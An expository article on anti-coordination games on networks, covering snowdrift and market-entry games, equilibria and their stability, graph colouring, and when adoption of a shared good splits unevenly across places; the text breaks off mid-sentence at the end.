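# Anti-coordination games on networks: why adoption of a shared good can limit itself and settle unevenly across space

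## What an anti-coordination game is and why joining can limit itself

In an anti-coordination game, the gain from an action falls as more of the relevant other people take it. A bar with room for sixty is pleasant with forty guests but unpleasant with ninety. A shared taxi can become less appealing as more strangers get in and the detours grow, and a vaccine does less for someone whose neighbours already have it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has many names for this structure. *The Coordination Gap* (2026), a study of turn-taking in repeated games, lists as related the congestion games that Rosenthal introduced in 1973, the market-entry games of Selten and Güth (1982) and the El Farol bar problem of the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994).

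When people take up a shared good one by one, and joining benefits each person less as more people join, adoption can stop before everyone has joined, even if nobody is barred from joining and everyone has the same tastes. If people respond mainly to those near them, identical people can make different choices, so that some places have joiners and others have none.

### Two players

Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, write the two-player game with four payoffs. Call the two actions joining and staying out. Each player's payoff is then:

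| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Joining pays** | a | b |
| **Staying out pays** | c | d |

The game is an anti-coordination game when c is greater than a and b is greater than d, so a player does better by staying out if the other joins and by joining if the other stays out. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing only their own action, and it is pure if each player settles on one action. This game has two pure equilibria, each with exactly one player joining, and the payoffs do not determine which equilibrium occurs.

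There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises. Suppose the other player joins with probability p. Joining then brings ap + b(1 − p) on average, and staying out brings cp + d(1 − p). A player will leave the choice to chance only if the two are equal, which happens at

p = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

Under the two inequalities, the numerator and denominator of p are both negative and the denominator is larger in absolute value, so p lies strictly between 0 and 1.

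In the snowdrift game, for example, two drivers are stopped on either side of a snowdrift. A clear road is worth 4 to each of them, and clearing it takes 2 units of effort, which they split if both shovel. If both shovel, each gets 3 (a). If only one shovels, that driver gets 2 (b) and the other gets 4 (c). If neither shovels, both get 0 (d). The formula gives p = (0 − 2)/(3 − 2 − 4 + 0) = 2/3. Each driver then expects about 2.67, less than the 3 each would get if both shovelled, because one time in nine neither does.

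In a coordination game the inequalities are reversed, so a is greater than c and d is greater than b. The usual example is choosing whether to drive on the left or the right. In the two pure equilibria, the players make the same choice. The same formula gives a mixed equilibrium, but p is now a tipping point. If others are more likely than p to join, the best reply is to join, and everyone does, whereas in an anti-coordination game the best reply would be to stay out.

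Economists call the actions in an anti-coordination game strategic substitutes, and those in a coordination game strategic complements. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) defines actions as substitutes if the extra payoff from doing more shrinks as others do more. In the snowdrift game, the extra payoff from shovelling is 2 if the other driver sits still and −1 if the other driver shovels. Whether other people's actions help or hurt a player is a separate matter in this framework, and it determines whether too many or too few people join.

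### A crowd of 100

Suppose there are 100 people and, for now, no network, so each person's choice affects everyone else equally. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, use a payoff that falls linearly as more people enter a market of fixed capacity. If the capacity is 60 and each entrant lowers the payoff by 0.1, the payoff from joining is 6 − 0.1n when n people join, and the payoff from staying out is 0.

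Adoption stops near 60. With 58 joiners, one more would earn 0.1, so someone joins. With 61, each joiner loses 0.1, so someone leaves. The only totals at which nobody can do better by switching are 59 and 60. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each person joins with probability 59/99 and the average number of joiners is 59.6. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026) restates the general pattern that, across the pure and mixed equilibria it describes, the expected number of entrants lies between the capacity minus one and the capacity. Real groups can get close to the predicted number quickly. Bejarano and Shortle quote Daniel Kahneman's recollection that the number of entrants came within one or two of it after very few trials.

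Sixty joiners is too many, though, because their total gain, n(6 − 0.1n), peaks at 90 when 30 people join and falls to zero at 60. The thirty-first person gains 2.9 by joining but lowers the gain of each of the thirty already there by 0.1, a total loss of 3.0. That person and the next twenty-eight still join because they consider only their own gain.

### Crowding and free-riding

The incentive to join can fall because of crowding or free-riding. In the two-player matrix, it falls from b − d to a − c when the other player switches from staying out to joining. That fall equals (b − a) + (c − d). The first bracket measures crowding, which is what a joiner loses when the other player also joins. The second measures free-riding, which is what a player who stays out gains when the other joins. In the snowdrift game, the first bracket is −1, since company makes shovelling easier, and the second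 is 4, so the fall comes entirely from free-riding. In the crowd of 100, those who stay out always get 0, so the fall comes entirely from crowding.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) plotted the payoff of each of two actions against the number of people who take one of them. If an action has the higher payoff when few people take it and the lower payoff when many do, the curves cross at a stable equilibrium with some people choosing each action. His everyday example of crowding is driving after a blizzard. Radio announcers urge everyone to stay at home, many do, and those who go out find the roads empty. Had the others known, they would have driven too, until driving was no better than staying in. Schelling concluded that an exaggerated warning may produce a better result than an accurate one, at least until people learn to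 discount it.

His example of free-riding was the tow cable. A rescue takes two cars but only one cable, so a driver who meets plenty of other drivers with cables has little reason to buy one. As more drivers carry cables, the payoff from travelling without one rises, while the payoff from carrying one hardly changes.

A variant of the crowd of 100 has the same shape. Let joining always pay 6, and let staying out pay 0.1n. The gap between the two payoffs is 6 − 0.1n, exactly as before, and adoption again stops near 60 (at 60 or 61, to be precise). Yet the total payoff of all 100 people behaves quite differently:

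| Number who join | Total payoff under crowding | Total payoff under free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 390 |
| 60 | 0 | 600 |
| 80 | −160 | 640 |
| 100 | −400 | 600 |

In the crowding case, the best number of people to join is 30, but 60 do. In the free-riding case, the best number is 80, but about 20 fewer join. Self-limitation is not in itself a failure, because without it all 100 people would join in the crowding case and lose 4 each. The problem is that people stop joining too late under crowding and too early under free-riding. Even under free-riding, universal adoption would be no better than having 60 people join, which matches what Schelling found for cables.

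Someone who knows only that 60 people in 100 have joined cannot tell whether to encourage the rest or discourage some of the 60. With many real goods, joining also harms some people and helps others. In Schelling's example of two highways, each driver who picks the second road slows everyone on it and relieves congestion on the first, and at equilibrium the second road can have too many drivers or too few.

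### How a crowd gets there

Even when an equilibrium exists, people may not reach it. El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays, and people wanted to go only if few others did. As the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem* explains, people stay home when they expect a crowd and fill the bar when they expect few others. Any forecast that everyone shares therefore turns out wrong. If all 100 people in the crowding example expect an empty bar, all 100 go, and if they then expect the same turnout next time, they all stay home.

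Best-response dynamics avoid this lurching by letting people move one at a time. In the version that Xia and colleagues use, each step picks one person at random, who switches to whichever choice has the higher payoff given what the others are doing now, and stays put in a tie. If the crowd of 100 starts with no joiners, the first 59 people to get a turn all join, the last of them for a gain of 0.1. The 60th would gain nothing and stays out, as does everyone after that. The result is 59 joiners and 41 non-joiners who differ only in when their turn came.

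Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology and require no calculation by anyone. The share of an action grows in proportion to its payoff advantage, because successful types reproduce or because people copy what works. If x is the share of joiners, the crowding example gives

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(6 − 10x).

The right-hand side is positive when x is between 0 and 0.6 and negative when x is between 0.6 and 1, so any crowd that starts with both joiners and non-joiners moves towards 60 per cent joiners.

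### Two meanings of "mixed"

"Sixty per cent join" can describe two different situations, and the literature calls both "mixed". In the first, a person randomises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* describe a player who gives each action a probability and then lets something like a coin decide. In the second, a stable fraction of a population or place joins, and each player sticks to one action. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, uses "mixed" in this second sense, for the frequencies of players taking each action.

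Average attendance can be nearly the same even when week-to-week variation and who attends are very different. If each of the 100 people joins with probability 59/99, the number of joiners has a standard deviation of about 5, so 54 one week and 65 the next would be unremarkable, and the group of joiners changes from week to week. If the same 59 people always join and the other 41 never do, attendance is 59 every week.

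The two states also differ in stability. Duffy and Hopkins applied a replicator equation to each person's own probability of joining, rather than to the share of joiners in the crowd, and proved that every equilibrium in which people randomise is unstable. With two players, if one happens to join a little more often, the other does better by joining a little less often, which gives the first still more reason to join. Small differences grow until some people always join and the rest never do. They also showed that, under a simple model in which people learn from their own past payoffs, play ends in such a sorted state with probability one, provided that the capacity is not a whole number (at exactly 60 the last joiner is indifferent, and the result is weaker). So the share of people who join can stay at 60 per cent even though no one keeps a 60 per cent chance of joining.

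### From a crowd to a network

A network is a set of nodes, here people or places, and the links between them. Two nodes that share a link are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) surveys games in which a player's payoff depends on the player's own action and the actions of their neighbours. A link in these games may stand for living close by or for friendship.

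A person's best response then depends only on what their neighbours do. With the snowdrift payoffs, for which p is 2/3, a person with six neighbours joins if three or fewer of them have joined, stays out if five or six have, and keeps their current choice if exactly four have. Each choice also affects people beyond the immediate neighbours. As Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) describe for public goods in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, when one person provides more, their neighbours free-ride and provide less, so the neighbours of those neighbours have to make up the difference.

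Schelling could assume that it does not matter which individuals make up the fraction who join. In the crowd of 100, any 59 or 60 people satisfy the condition, which allows more than 10^28 different lists of joiners. Who joins does matter once links are uneven. Galeotti and colleagues give the example of a star, in which a central player is linked to every outer player and the outer players are not linked to each other. Everyone wants at least one joiner among themselves and their neighbours, but would rather a neighbour joined than join themselves. With five outer players, there are two pure equilibria. Either the centre joins and the outer five free-ride, or the outer five join and the centre free-rides. Adoption can therefore be one in six or five in six with the same people, payoffs and links. *Complementarity and social networks* distinguishes the complete network, where everyone is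 linked to everyone and payoffs fix the number who choose each action, from other networks, where the pattern of links has a large influence. On a street or contact network, then, working out how many people join also requires asking who joins, and where.

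## Theory of yes-or-no choices on a fixed network

On a network, each person plays the two-player game with every neighbour at once, makes one choice for all of them, and adds up the payoffs. Suppose someone has k neighbours, n of whom have joined. With the payoffs a, b, c and d as before, joining brings an + b(k − n) and staying out brings cn + d(k − n). Xia and colleagues subtract the second from the first and get

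(a − b − c + d)n − (d − b)k.

In an anti-coordination game the first bracket is negative, so joining has the higher payoff exactly when n is less than τk. Here τ (tau) is the probability p from the two-player mixed equilibrium, (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). A person therefore joins if less than a fraction τ of their neighbours have joined, stays out if more than τ have, and keeps their current choice if exactly τ have.

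Someone whose k neighbours have all joined wants to leave, because k is above the threshold τk, and someone whose neighbours have all stayed out wants to join. So on any network where everyone has a neighbour, neither universal adoption nor universal refusal can be an equilibrium, however attractive joining is.

Small neighbourhoods make this limit much tighter. With τ at 0.99, all but one person in a crowd of 100 join. On a ring, where each person has two neighbours, the same τ means a person joins unless both neighbours have. Two people who stay out therefore cannot be neighbours, and joiners form runs of at most two. Adoption on the ring ends up between a half and two-thirds, and this range is the same for any τ between 1/2 and 1.

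### Why play stops when people move one at a time

Let τ be 1/2. Call a link alike if the people at its two ends make the same choice, and unlike if they make different choices. A person switches only if more than half of their neighbours make the same choice as they do. Switching makes their alike links unlike and their unlike links alike, and changes no other links, so the number of unlike links in the network rises by at least one. A network with m links can have at most m unlike ones, so after at most m switches nobody wants to switch. *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings* (Kun, Powers and Reyzin, 2013) gives this argument for any number of actions. It holds for every starting state and every order of turns, provided that nobody who wants to switch waits forever for a turn.

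For other values of τ, the links need weights. A link between two joiners has weight 1 − τ, a link between two people who stay out has weight τ, and an unlike link has weight zero. When a person with k neighbours, n of whom have joined, also joins, n links go from zero to 1 − τ and k − n links go from τ to zero, so the total weight changes by n − τk. This change is negative exactly when the person wants to join. Leaving changes the total by τk − n, which is negative exactly when the person wants to leave. Every switch therefore lowers the total, so no state can recur and play must stop. With the snowdrift payoffs (τ = 2/3), the total starts at no more than 2m/3 and each switch lowers it by at least 1/3, so there can be at most 2m switches.

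*Complementarity and social networks* states this through a potential function, a single number for the whole network that, when one person switches action, changes by exactly as much as that person's payoff. The cost above is the negative of this function, rescaled. In *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025) allow links of different weights and people with a personal leaning towards one action. They prove that an exact potential exists if and only if each link has the same weight in both directions, whatever the personal leanings.

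A guarantee that play eventually stops does not guarantee that it stops soon. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) recounts an earlier result that finding even one pure equilibrium is PLS-complete when links can have arbitrary weights, including negative ones. This means that no known method is sure to find one quickly on every such network.

### Why identical people can get stuck in step

In a square of four houses, each house has two neighbours. If all four have joined, τ is 1/2 and the houses move one at a time, the first to move leaves because both its neighbours have joined. Each of those neighbours now has one joiner out of two, which is a tie, and stays in. Only the house diagonally opposite still has two joined neighbours, so it leaves too. All four links then connect a house that has joined to one that has left, and play stops after two switches.

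If all four houses have joined and they all move at the same moment, each sees two joiners and leaves. In the next round each sees none and joins. This cycle repeats forever, and the number of unlike links stays at zero. The proof of convergence fails here because each house calculates its gain as if the others will not change their choices. The same cycle occurs for every τ on every network where each person has a neighbour, because everyone wants to leave when all have joined and to join when nobody has. Even on a star, the centre and the tips switch together.

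A cleverer deterministic rule would not help the four houses reach an equilibrium. Suppose that every position in a network looks like every other, and that everyone has the same payoffs and follows the same deterministic rule at the same time. If they have all done the same thing so far, they have the same information and memories, so they will all do the same thing next. But neither everyone adopting nor no one adopting can be an equilibrium, so they can reach one only if something makes one person act differently from another.

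The order of moves alone can determine the outcome. In the square, the first house to move decides which pair of corners stays in, even though it is otherwise identical to the others.

Random timing also stops neighbours from switching in step forever. Suppose two neighbours have both joined, and each reconsiders with probability 1/2 in every round, independently of the other. The chance that exactly one of them moves, leaving one in and one out, is 1/2 per round, so the chance that they are still in step after ten rounds is below one in a thousand. Bramoullé, López-Pintado and colleagues (2004), in *Network formation and anti-coordination games*, report a similar general result for a game in which people also choose their links. They find that if everyone gets a chance to revise with a fixed, independent probability below one, play reaches an equilibrium with certainty in the long run.

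People can also decide who joins by using labels that have no effect on payoffs. If the four houses are numbered 1 to 4 in order, the rule "odd numbers join" immediately gives neighbours different choices, even if everyone chooses at the same time. But the labels have to fit the network. On a street with odd numbers down one side and even numbers down the other, this rule would give next-door neighbours the same choice.

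The last solution is a shared signal. The two drivers at the snowdrift could toss a coin that both can see, and agree that one shovels on heads and the other on tails. Each then gets 3 on average, compared with about 2.67 when they randomise separately, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. The coin helps only because the agreement gives the drivers different rules. If both shovelled on heads, they would still make the same choice.

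On any network, identical people can all play the same mixed equilibrium, because everyone is indifferent if each person joins with probability τ. When τ is 1/2, though, only half of the links on average connect people who choose differently. *Complementarity and social networks* proves that no equilibrium in which everyone randomises is a global maximum of the potential.

### When everyone can differ from every neighbour

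By the count of unlike links, the best possible state has no alike links. The economist Yann Bramoullé worked out when such a state exists, and what follows from it, in *Complementarity and social networks*, the forerunner of his 2007 article *Anti-coordination and social interactions*. Everyone can differ from all their neighbours exactly when the network is bipartite, meaning that its nodes fall into two groups and every link runs between the groups. On such a network, one group can join while the other stays out. Conversely, if a state has no alike links, the joiners and non-joiners are the two groups.

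A network is bipartite if its members can be split into those who join and those who stay out so that every link connects one of each. To test a connected network, we can start with any one person joining, keep all their neighbours out, let the neighbours' other neighbours join, and continue outwards. This leads to a contradiction exactly when the network contains a closed loop with an odd number of links. Stars and trees have no such loop, and neither does a street grid without diagonals, where the split forms a chessboard pattern. A connected bipartite network has exactly two such splits, each the reverse of the other.

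Bramoullé proved that bipartite networks are the only ones where the lowest-cost equilibria do not depend on the payoffs. On these networks, a perfect split has zero cost for every τ, so making joining more or less attractive leaves it in place. About half the people on a large grid join whether τ is 0.1 or 0.9, and a star has the same two outcomes for every τ, with either only the centre joining or only the tips. In a crowd where everyone affects everyone, by contrast, the share of joiners follows τ.

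Those equilibria matter when people occasionally make mistakes. If a person is less likely to make a mistake the more they lose by it, then as mistakes become rare, play spends almost all its time in the lowest-cost states. Without mistakes, play can stop at other equilibria. On the square at τ = 1/2, for example, play can stop with two adjacent houses in and the other two out, because all four face a tie, even though only two of the four links join houses that made different choices.

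A network can get stuck short of a perfect split even without ties. One of Bramoullé's examples is a tree of 13 people in which a central person has three neighbours, each of whom has three more neighbours. With τ at 1/2, the perfect splits have 3 or 10 joiners. One of the three branches can also settle the opposite way from the other two, which leaves one alike link at the centre and gives 5 or 8 joiners. Nobody is indifferent in these states. The same 13 people with the same payoffs can therefore end up at any of four adoption levels.

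On some networks a better payoff from joining even reduces adoption. Suppose four central people all have links to one another, and each also has two outer neighbours with no other links, which makes 12 people in all. The outer people always do the opposite of their central neighbour. At the lowest-cost equilibria, the numbers are:

| τ | Central joiners (of 4) | Outer joiners (of 8) | Total joiners (of 12) |
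|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Above 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Each central person who joins pushes two outer people out. A subsidy for joining would lower the number of joiners while raising the number of links between them. Bramoullé shows that the number of such links never falls as joining becomes more attractive. This network is unusual, with a few well-connected people and many poorly connected ones, so the example shows what can happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

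A perfect split may also be bad for the people in it. In another of his examples, two neighbouring cities choose between clean and polluting power. Each gets 3 if both are clean and nothing if both pollute. If they differ, the clean city gets 1 and the polluter gets 4. On a grid, the chessboard pattern gives each pair of neighbours a total of 5, while universal clean power would give them 6. But universal clean power is not an equilibrium, because any city would gain by switching to polluting power.

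### Triangles, pentagons and frustration

In a triangle, two of the three people must make the same choice. One person joins if τ is below 1/2, and two join if it is above. At exactly 1/2, both outcomes are equilibria, and the two people who match are indifferent. If indifferent people toss a coin instead of keeping their current choice, the choices never settle and keep changing among the six non-uniform states. Each of these states has exactly one link between people who make the same choice.

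A ring of five has the same problem. The number of changes between joining and staying out around the ring must be even, because a full circuit ends where it began. At most four of the five links can therefore connect people who make different choices. With τ at 1/2, every equilibrium has exactly one link between people who make the same choice, since the middle person of any three matching people in a row would want to switch. This matching pair can be at any of the five links, and either both join or both stay out, which gives ten equilibria with two or three joiners each. All five positions are identical, so only the history of moves can determine where the matching pair ends up.

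Bramoullé uses frustration, a term from physics, for the smallest number of links that must be removed to make a network bipartite. This number is one for any ring with an odd number of people. For 100 people who are all linked to one another, it is 2,450 out of 4,950, because even the best division, into two groups of 50, leaves 1,225 links inside each group. In denser networks, people can generally differ from a smaller share of their neighbours.

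### Colouring and the maximum cut

Mathematicians know these problems as graph colouring. A proper colouring gives every node a colour so that no two linked nodes share one, and a network is bipartite exactly when two colours are enough. Kun and colleagues study a looser version in which a person's payoff is the number of neighbours with a different colour, and a colouring is stable if nobody can raise their payoff by changing colour. With two colours, this is the game with τ at 1/2, so the convergence proof guarantees that a stable colouring exists.

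Finding the best equilibrium is harder. When τ is 1/2, the equilibrium with the most unlike links divides people into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which computer scientists call a maximum cut. Finding a maximum cut is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked on every network would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast solution. *Complementarity and social networks* notes that a fast method does exist for planar networks, which can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. A street map with no bridges or tunnels is planar, but a map of who meets whom usually is not.

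People who respond only to their neighbours stop at the first state that nobody wants to leave, which may be well short of the maximum cut. Kun and colleagues show that the worst equilibrium has at least half as many unlike links as the best, because each person in a stable two-colouring differs from at least half of their neighbours, which makes at least half of all links unlike. The square with two adjacent joiners is exactly at this limit. Xia and colleagues counted equilibria and found that even small networks can have very many, so a town that is far from the maximum cut may still be at an equilibrium of this game.

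In a strict equilibrium, each person would lose by switching, so the equilibrium survives even if people break ties at random. Some networks, like the triangle at τ = 1/2, have no strict equilibrium, and Kun and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete. A strict equilibrium can also have a lower total payoff than a state that leaves someone indifferent, as in one of their networks, where the totals are 40 and 42.

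### When people also choose their links

So far the network has been fixed. In the 2004 model of Bramoullé and colleagues, each person chooses both an action and whom to link to. Anyone can form a link without the other person's consent, but must bear its full cost. If the cost is low enough, everyone links to everyone, and the share choosing each action is close to the mixed-equilibrium probability, as in a crowd. At a higher cost, people stop forming links to others who choose the same action. If both partners also get a higher payoff from differing than from matching, the network becomes bipartite, and frustration disappears because people have dropped the links that cause it. If a link costs more than it can return, nobody forms any.

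The cost of links also changes how unequal the two groups can be. Suppose there are 100 people, and a link is worth 1 to each partner if they differ and nothing if they match. Their formula then gives these possible sizes for either group in a strict equilibrium:

| Cost of a link | Smallest group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 |

A split into groups of 90 and ten can be stable, even though members of the smaller group have far more possible partners. Suppose the ten pay for all the links. Each of the 90 then gets ten free links, worth 10 in total. Anyone who switched to the smaller group would have 89 possible partners but would pay 0.9 for each link, leaving a payoff of only 8.9. The total payoff from this stable split is 990, compared with 2,750 for two groups of 50.

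Very uneven adoption can therefore last among identical people even though they chose the network themselves. The model suits traders or colleagues better than households, which mostly cannot choose their neighbors.

### When some people want to match and others to differ

Everything above assumes that everyone wants to differ. Suppose instead that Ann wants to match Ben, while Ben wants to differ from Ann. If both have joined, Ben leaves. Ann then leaves to match him, Ben joins again, Ann follows, and they are back where they started. None of the four states is a pure equilibrium, so they keep cycling even if they move one at a time. No potential exists either, because changing their link from alike to unlike benefits Ben and hurts Ann.

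One-sided attention can cause the same trouble when everybody wants to differ. Vanelli and colleagues describe three people in a ring, each of whom cares only about differing from the next. With only two choices, at least one person always matches the next and wants to switch. Kun and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one-way links has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, and they cite Cao and Yang's proof that the same is true for groups that mix people like Ann with people like Ben.

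Most members of such a group can be satisfied even if it has no equilibrium, which would require everyone to be satisfied at once. In *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions*, everyone has eight neighbours. A conformist is satisfied if at least four of them make the same choice as they do, and a rebel is satisfied if at most four do. If everyone makes their first choice by tossing a fair coin, each person of either type has about a 64 per cent chance of being satisfied straight away.

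Vanelli and colleagues give conditions under which that is possible. They separate a core of people who want to match one another from the rest. If people have no personal leanings, a pure equilibrium with a unanimous core exists when each core member has at least as much link weight inside the core as outside it, and the rest can reach an equilibrium among themselves once the core's choice is fixed. The second condition always holds if, among the rest, any two people influence each other equally. A personal leaning towards the core's choice makes the first condition easier to meet, and a leaning against it makes it harder.

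Suppose, for example, that three friends are linked to one another and all want to match their neighbours. One of them also has some neighbours who want to differ from her and have no other links. With one or two such neighbours, the three friends can all join while those neighbours stay out. With three, the condition fails, and in this case no pure equilibrium exists. All three neighbours always end up doing the opposite of what she does, and they outnumber her two friends, so she always wants to switch. In general, the conditions are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary.

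Play may never reach a unanimous core. In one example, seven people want to match, but two trios among them pay attention only to their own members. If the trios start on opposite choices, they stay there forever. The core cannot get stuck in such a split if, however it is divided into two camps, someone in one of them would want to change sides whatever people outside the core are doing. Suppose also that each core member's links inside the core strictly outweigh their outside links and personal leaning combined, and that influence among people outside the core runs equally both ways. Then, if people revise their choices one at a time in random order, play eventually settles into equilibria with a unanimous core.

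The results extend to a core made of two rival camps, whose members want to match their own side and differ from the other. Swapping the names of the two actions for one camp turns this into an ordinary matching game, in which unanimity corresponds to polarisation in the original game. The same renaming explains why bipartite networks are well behaved. If everyone wants to differ from their neighbours, swapping the action names on one side of a bipartite network produces a game in which everyone wants to match, and agreement in that game corresponds to a perfect split in the original.

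The two motives can also exist in the same person. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents*, model people who want to act differently from their neighbours but hold similar opinions to them, and who dislike acting against their own opinion. They prove that play still converges if influence is mutual and everyone has the same parameters. Universal adoption is impossible under the plain threshold rule, but here it can be an equilibrium if opinions matter enough, because people who would rather avoid the crowd can all adopt if they all believe adopting is better. When neither action has a built-in advantage and the model's other weight, λ, is one half, universal adoption becomes an equilibrium once β, the weight on opinion, exceeds one half.

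## Theory of when a uniform outcome holds and when it splits

So far each node of the network has been one person who joins or stays out. A node can also be a place, such as a street or a village, where some fraction of the residents join, say forty per cent. Whether this partial adoption lasts depends on how strongly people crowd others in their own place compared with how strongly they crowd people in neighbouring places.

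### Deriving the condition

Let p_i be the share of people at place i who have joined, and suppose that joining there pays more than staying out by

v − h(s·p_i + sum of p_j over the neighbours of i).

Here v is the gain from joining when nobody has joined anywhere, and h is how much that gain falls when one neighbouring place goes from no adoption to full adoption. Full adoption at home lowers the gain s times as much as full adoption in one neighbouring place. The formula covers free-riding as well as crowding, because only the difference between the payoffs from joining and not joining affects what people choose.

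Under replicator dynamics, this gives

rate of change of p_i = p_i(1 − p_i) × [v − h(s·p_i + sum of neighbours' p_j)].

Suppose every place has k neighbours and the same share of joiners, p*. The share stops changing when the square bracket is zero, so

p* = v / (h(s + k)).

This lies strictly between 0 and 1 if joining is attractive when nobody has joined (v is positive) and unattractive when everybody has (v is less than h(s + k)).

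Now let the share at each place differ from p* by a small amount d_i. To first order,

rate of change of d_i = −h·p*(1 − p*) × (s·d_i + sum of neighbours' d_j).

Each place's deviation depends on its neighbours' deviations, which makes the equations hard to read. They are simpler for patterns in which, at every place, the neighbours' deviations add up to the same multiple of the place's own. For example, if the deviations on a ring of four places alternate between d and −d, the deviations of each place's two neighbours add up to −2 times its own. The multiplier is an eigenvalue of the network, usually written λ. A network of n places has n independent patterns of this kind, and any set of deviations is a sum of them.

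For a pattern with eigenvalue λ, the bracket in the last equation becomes (s + λ)d_i. The pattern therefore dies out if s + λ is positive and grows if it is negative. All patterns die out exactly when this holds for the lowest eigenvalue, which is always negative if the network has any links:

**s > |λmin|.**

This condition does not include v or h, so a subsidy that raises v changes how many people join but cannot make an unstable uniform state stable, as long as p* stays between 0 and 1.

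If places have different numbers of neighbours, their shares in a mixed state usually differ as well, but the condition for stability is the same. As with single choices, there is a potential, here

v × (sum of p_i) − (h/2) × (sum of p_i × (s·p_i + sum of neighbours' p_j)).

The potential's slope in the direction of p_i is the gain from joining at place i, so replicator dynamics always move uphill. When s exceeds |λmin|, the potential is strictly concave with a single peak, and the shares converge to it from any start in which every place has both joiners and non-joiners. When s is below |λmin|, a state with both at every place can only be a saddle, so every stable state has at least one place where everybody joins or nobody does.

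### Four places in a ring

The eigenvalues of a ring of four are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the uniform state is stable only if s is above 2. An example with h equal to 1, and v chosen so that the uniform share is one half, shows why. Suppose two opposite places rise to 51 per cent while the other two fall to 49. At a place with 51 per cent, the extra joiners lower the gain from joining by 0.01s, while the shortfall in the two neighbouring places raises it by 0.02. If s is 3, the first effect is larger and the share falls back. If s is 1, the second effect is larger, so joining is still worthwhile there and the gap widens.

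Crowding within a place therefore preserves the mixture, while crowding between places breaks it. Both reduce total adoption in the same way. If adoption rises by one point in all four places, the gain falls by 0.01(s + 2) everywhere and the rise reverses for any value of s, so only the division between places can become unstable.

Where the shares end up after the uniform state breaks depends on v. With s and h both at 1, the ring has these states:

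| v | Unstable uniform share | Stable split state | Average share after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6, 0, 0.6, 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 1, 0.4, 1, 0.4 | 0.7 |

Places where everyone joins sit next to places where no one does only when v is between 1 and 2. Below that range, two places are empty and only some people join in the other two, because home crowding stops adoption before everyone has joined. Above it, two places are full and only some people join in the other two. Splitting raises average adoption when joining is unattractive and lowers it when joining is attractive. A ring-shaped city whose identical users split also meets the condition.

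The same derivation applies when each place holds a single person, and p_i is then that person's probability of joining. People do not crowd themselves, so s is 0, and any network with at least one link has a lowest eigenvalue of −1 or below. No equilibrium in which everyone randomises can therefore be stable, which agrees with what Duffy and Hopkins proved for a crowd. Adoption can be stable at 60 per cent only if each place has many people and they crowd one another.

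### When every place affects every other

In a complete network, where all places are neighbours, the lowest eigenvalue is −1 however many places there are. The mixture is therefore stable if s is above 1, meaning that each person at home counts for more than each person elsewhere.

At s = 1, a joiner has the same effect wherever he or she lives, so the gain from joining is v − h × (the sum of all places' shares) everywhere. The model is then equivalent to the well-mixed crowd, and payoffs determine the total number of joiners but not how they are spread across places. Suppose the 100 people in the earlier example live in ten villages of ten. The 60 joiners could be six from each village, or everyone from six villages and no one from the other four. In both cases, each joiner is equally affected by the other 59, and nobody gains by changing their choice.

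Replicator dynamics preserve such differences. Because the gain is the same everywhere, the odds of joining, p/(1 − p), rise or fall by the same factor in every place, so a village that starts with twice the odds of another keeps twice the odds. Uneven adoption in this kind of crowd would reflect its starting conditions, and even the smallest change in s would push it towards uniformity or a split.

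### Two populations that partly mix

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, derived the condition for two groups. In the hawk-dove game, hawks fight over a resource and doves give way, so a player does better as a hawk among doves and as a dove among hawks. One of their examples is a trader who bargains with both fellow villagers and visitors. Encounters with the other group have weight κ (kappa), and encounters within the group have weight 1 − κ.

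They proved that the mixture is stable when κ is below one half. For two linked places, the lowest eigenvalue is −1 and s here is (1 − κ)/κ, so this condition is equivalent to s > 1.

Their payoffs give a mixture of two-thirds hawks. When κ is between 1/2 and 2/3, one group is all hawks and the other contains both types. At κ = 0.6, for example, one-sixth of the second group are hawks. Above κ = 2/3, the second group is all doves. In general, this upper cutoff equals the larger of the hawk and dove shares in the mixture, so the intermediate range disappears when the mixture is half and half. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the analysis to all symmetric games with two players and two actions, and found ten regions with different sets of stable states.

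This assumes that each person uses the same action in both kinds of encounter. That is reasonable if a trader cannot tell villagers from visitors, or if a firm cannot change its pay scheme with each customer. If people could choose separately for each group, the two kinds of encounter would be separate games, and one number could not describe the balance between them.

### Effort instead of a yes or no

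Many shared goods allow people to do more or less. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, give the example of heating a flat, which also warms the flats next door. Suppose everyone wants a total of 1, counting their own effort in full and each neighbour's effort at a fraction δ (delta). The best response is then

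x_i = max(0, 1 − δ × sum of neighbours' efforts).

People make up any shortfall in what their neighbours provide, and do nothing if the neighbours already provide enough. The same rule describes firms that sell similar products, where a firm's most profitable output falls as a rival produces more.

Bramoullé et al. proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium if
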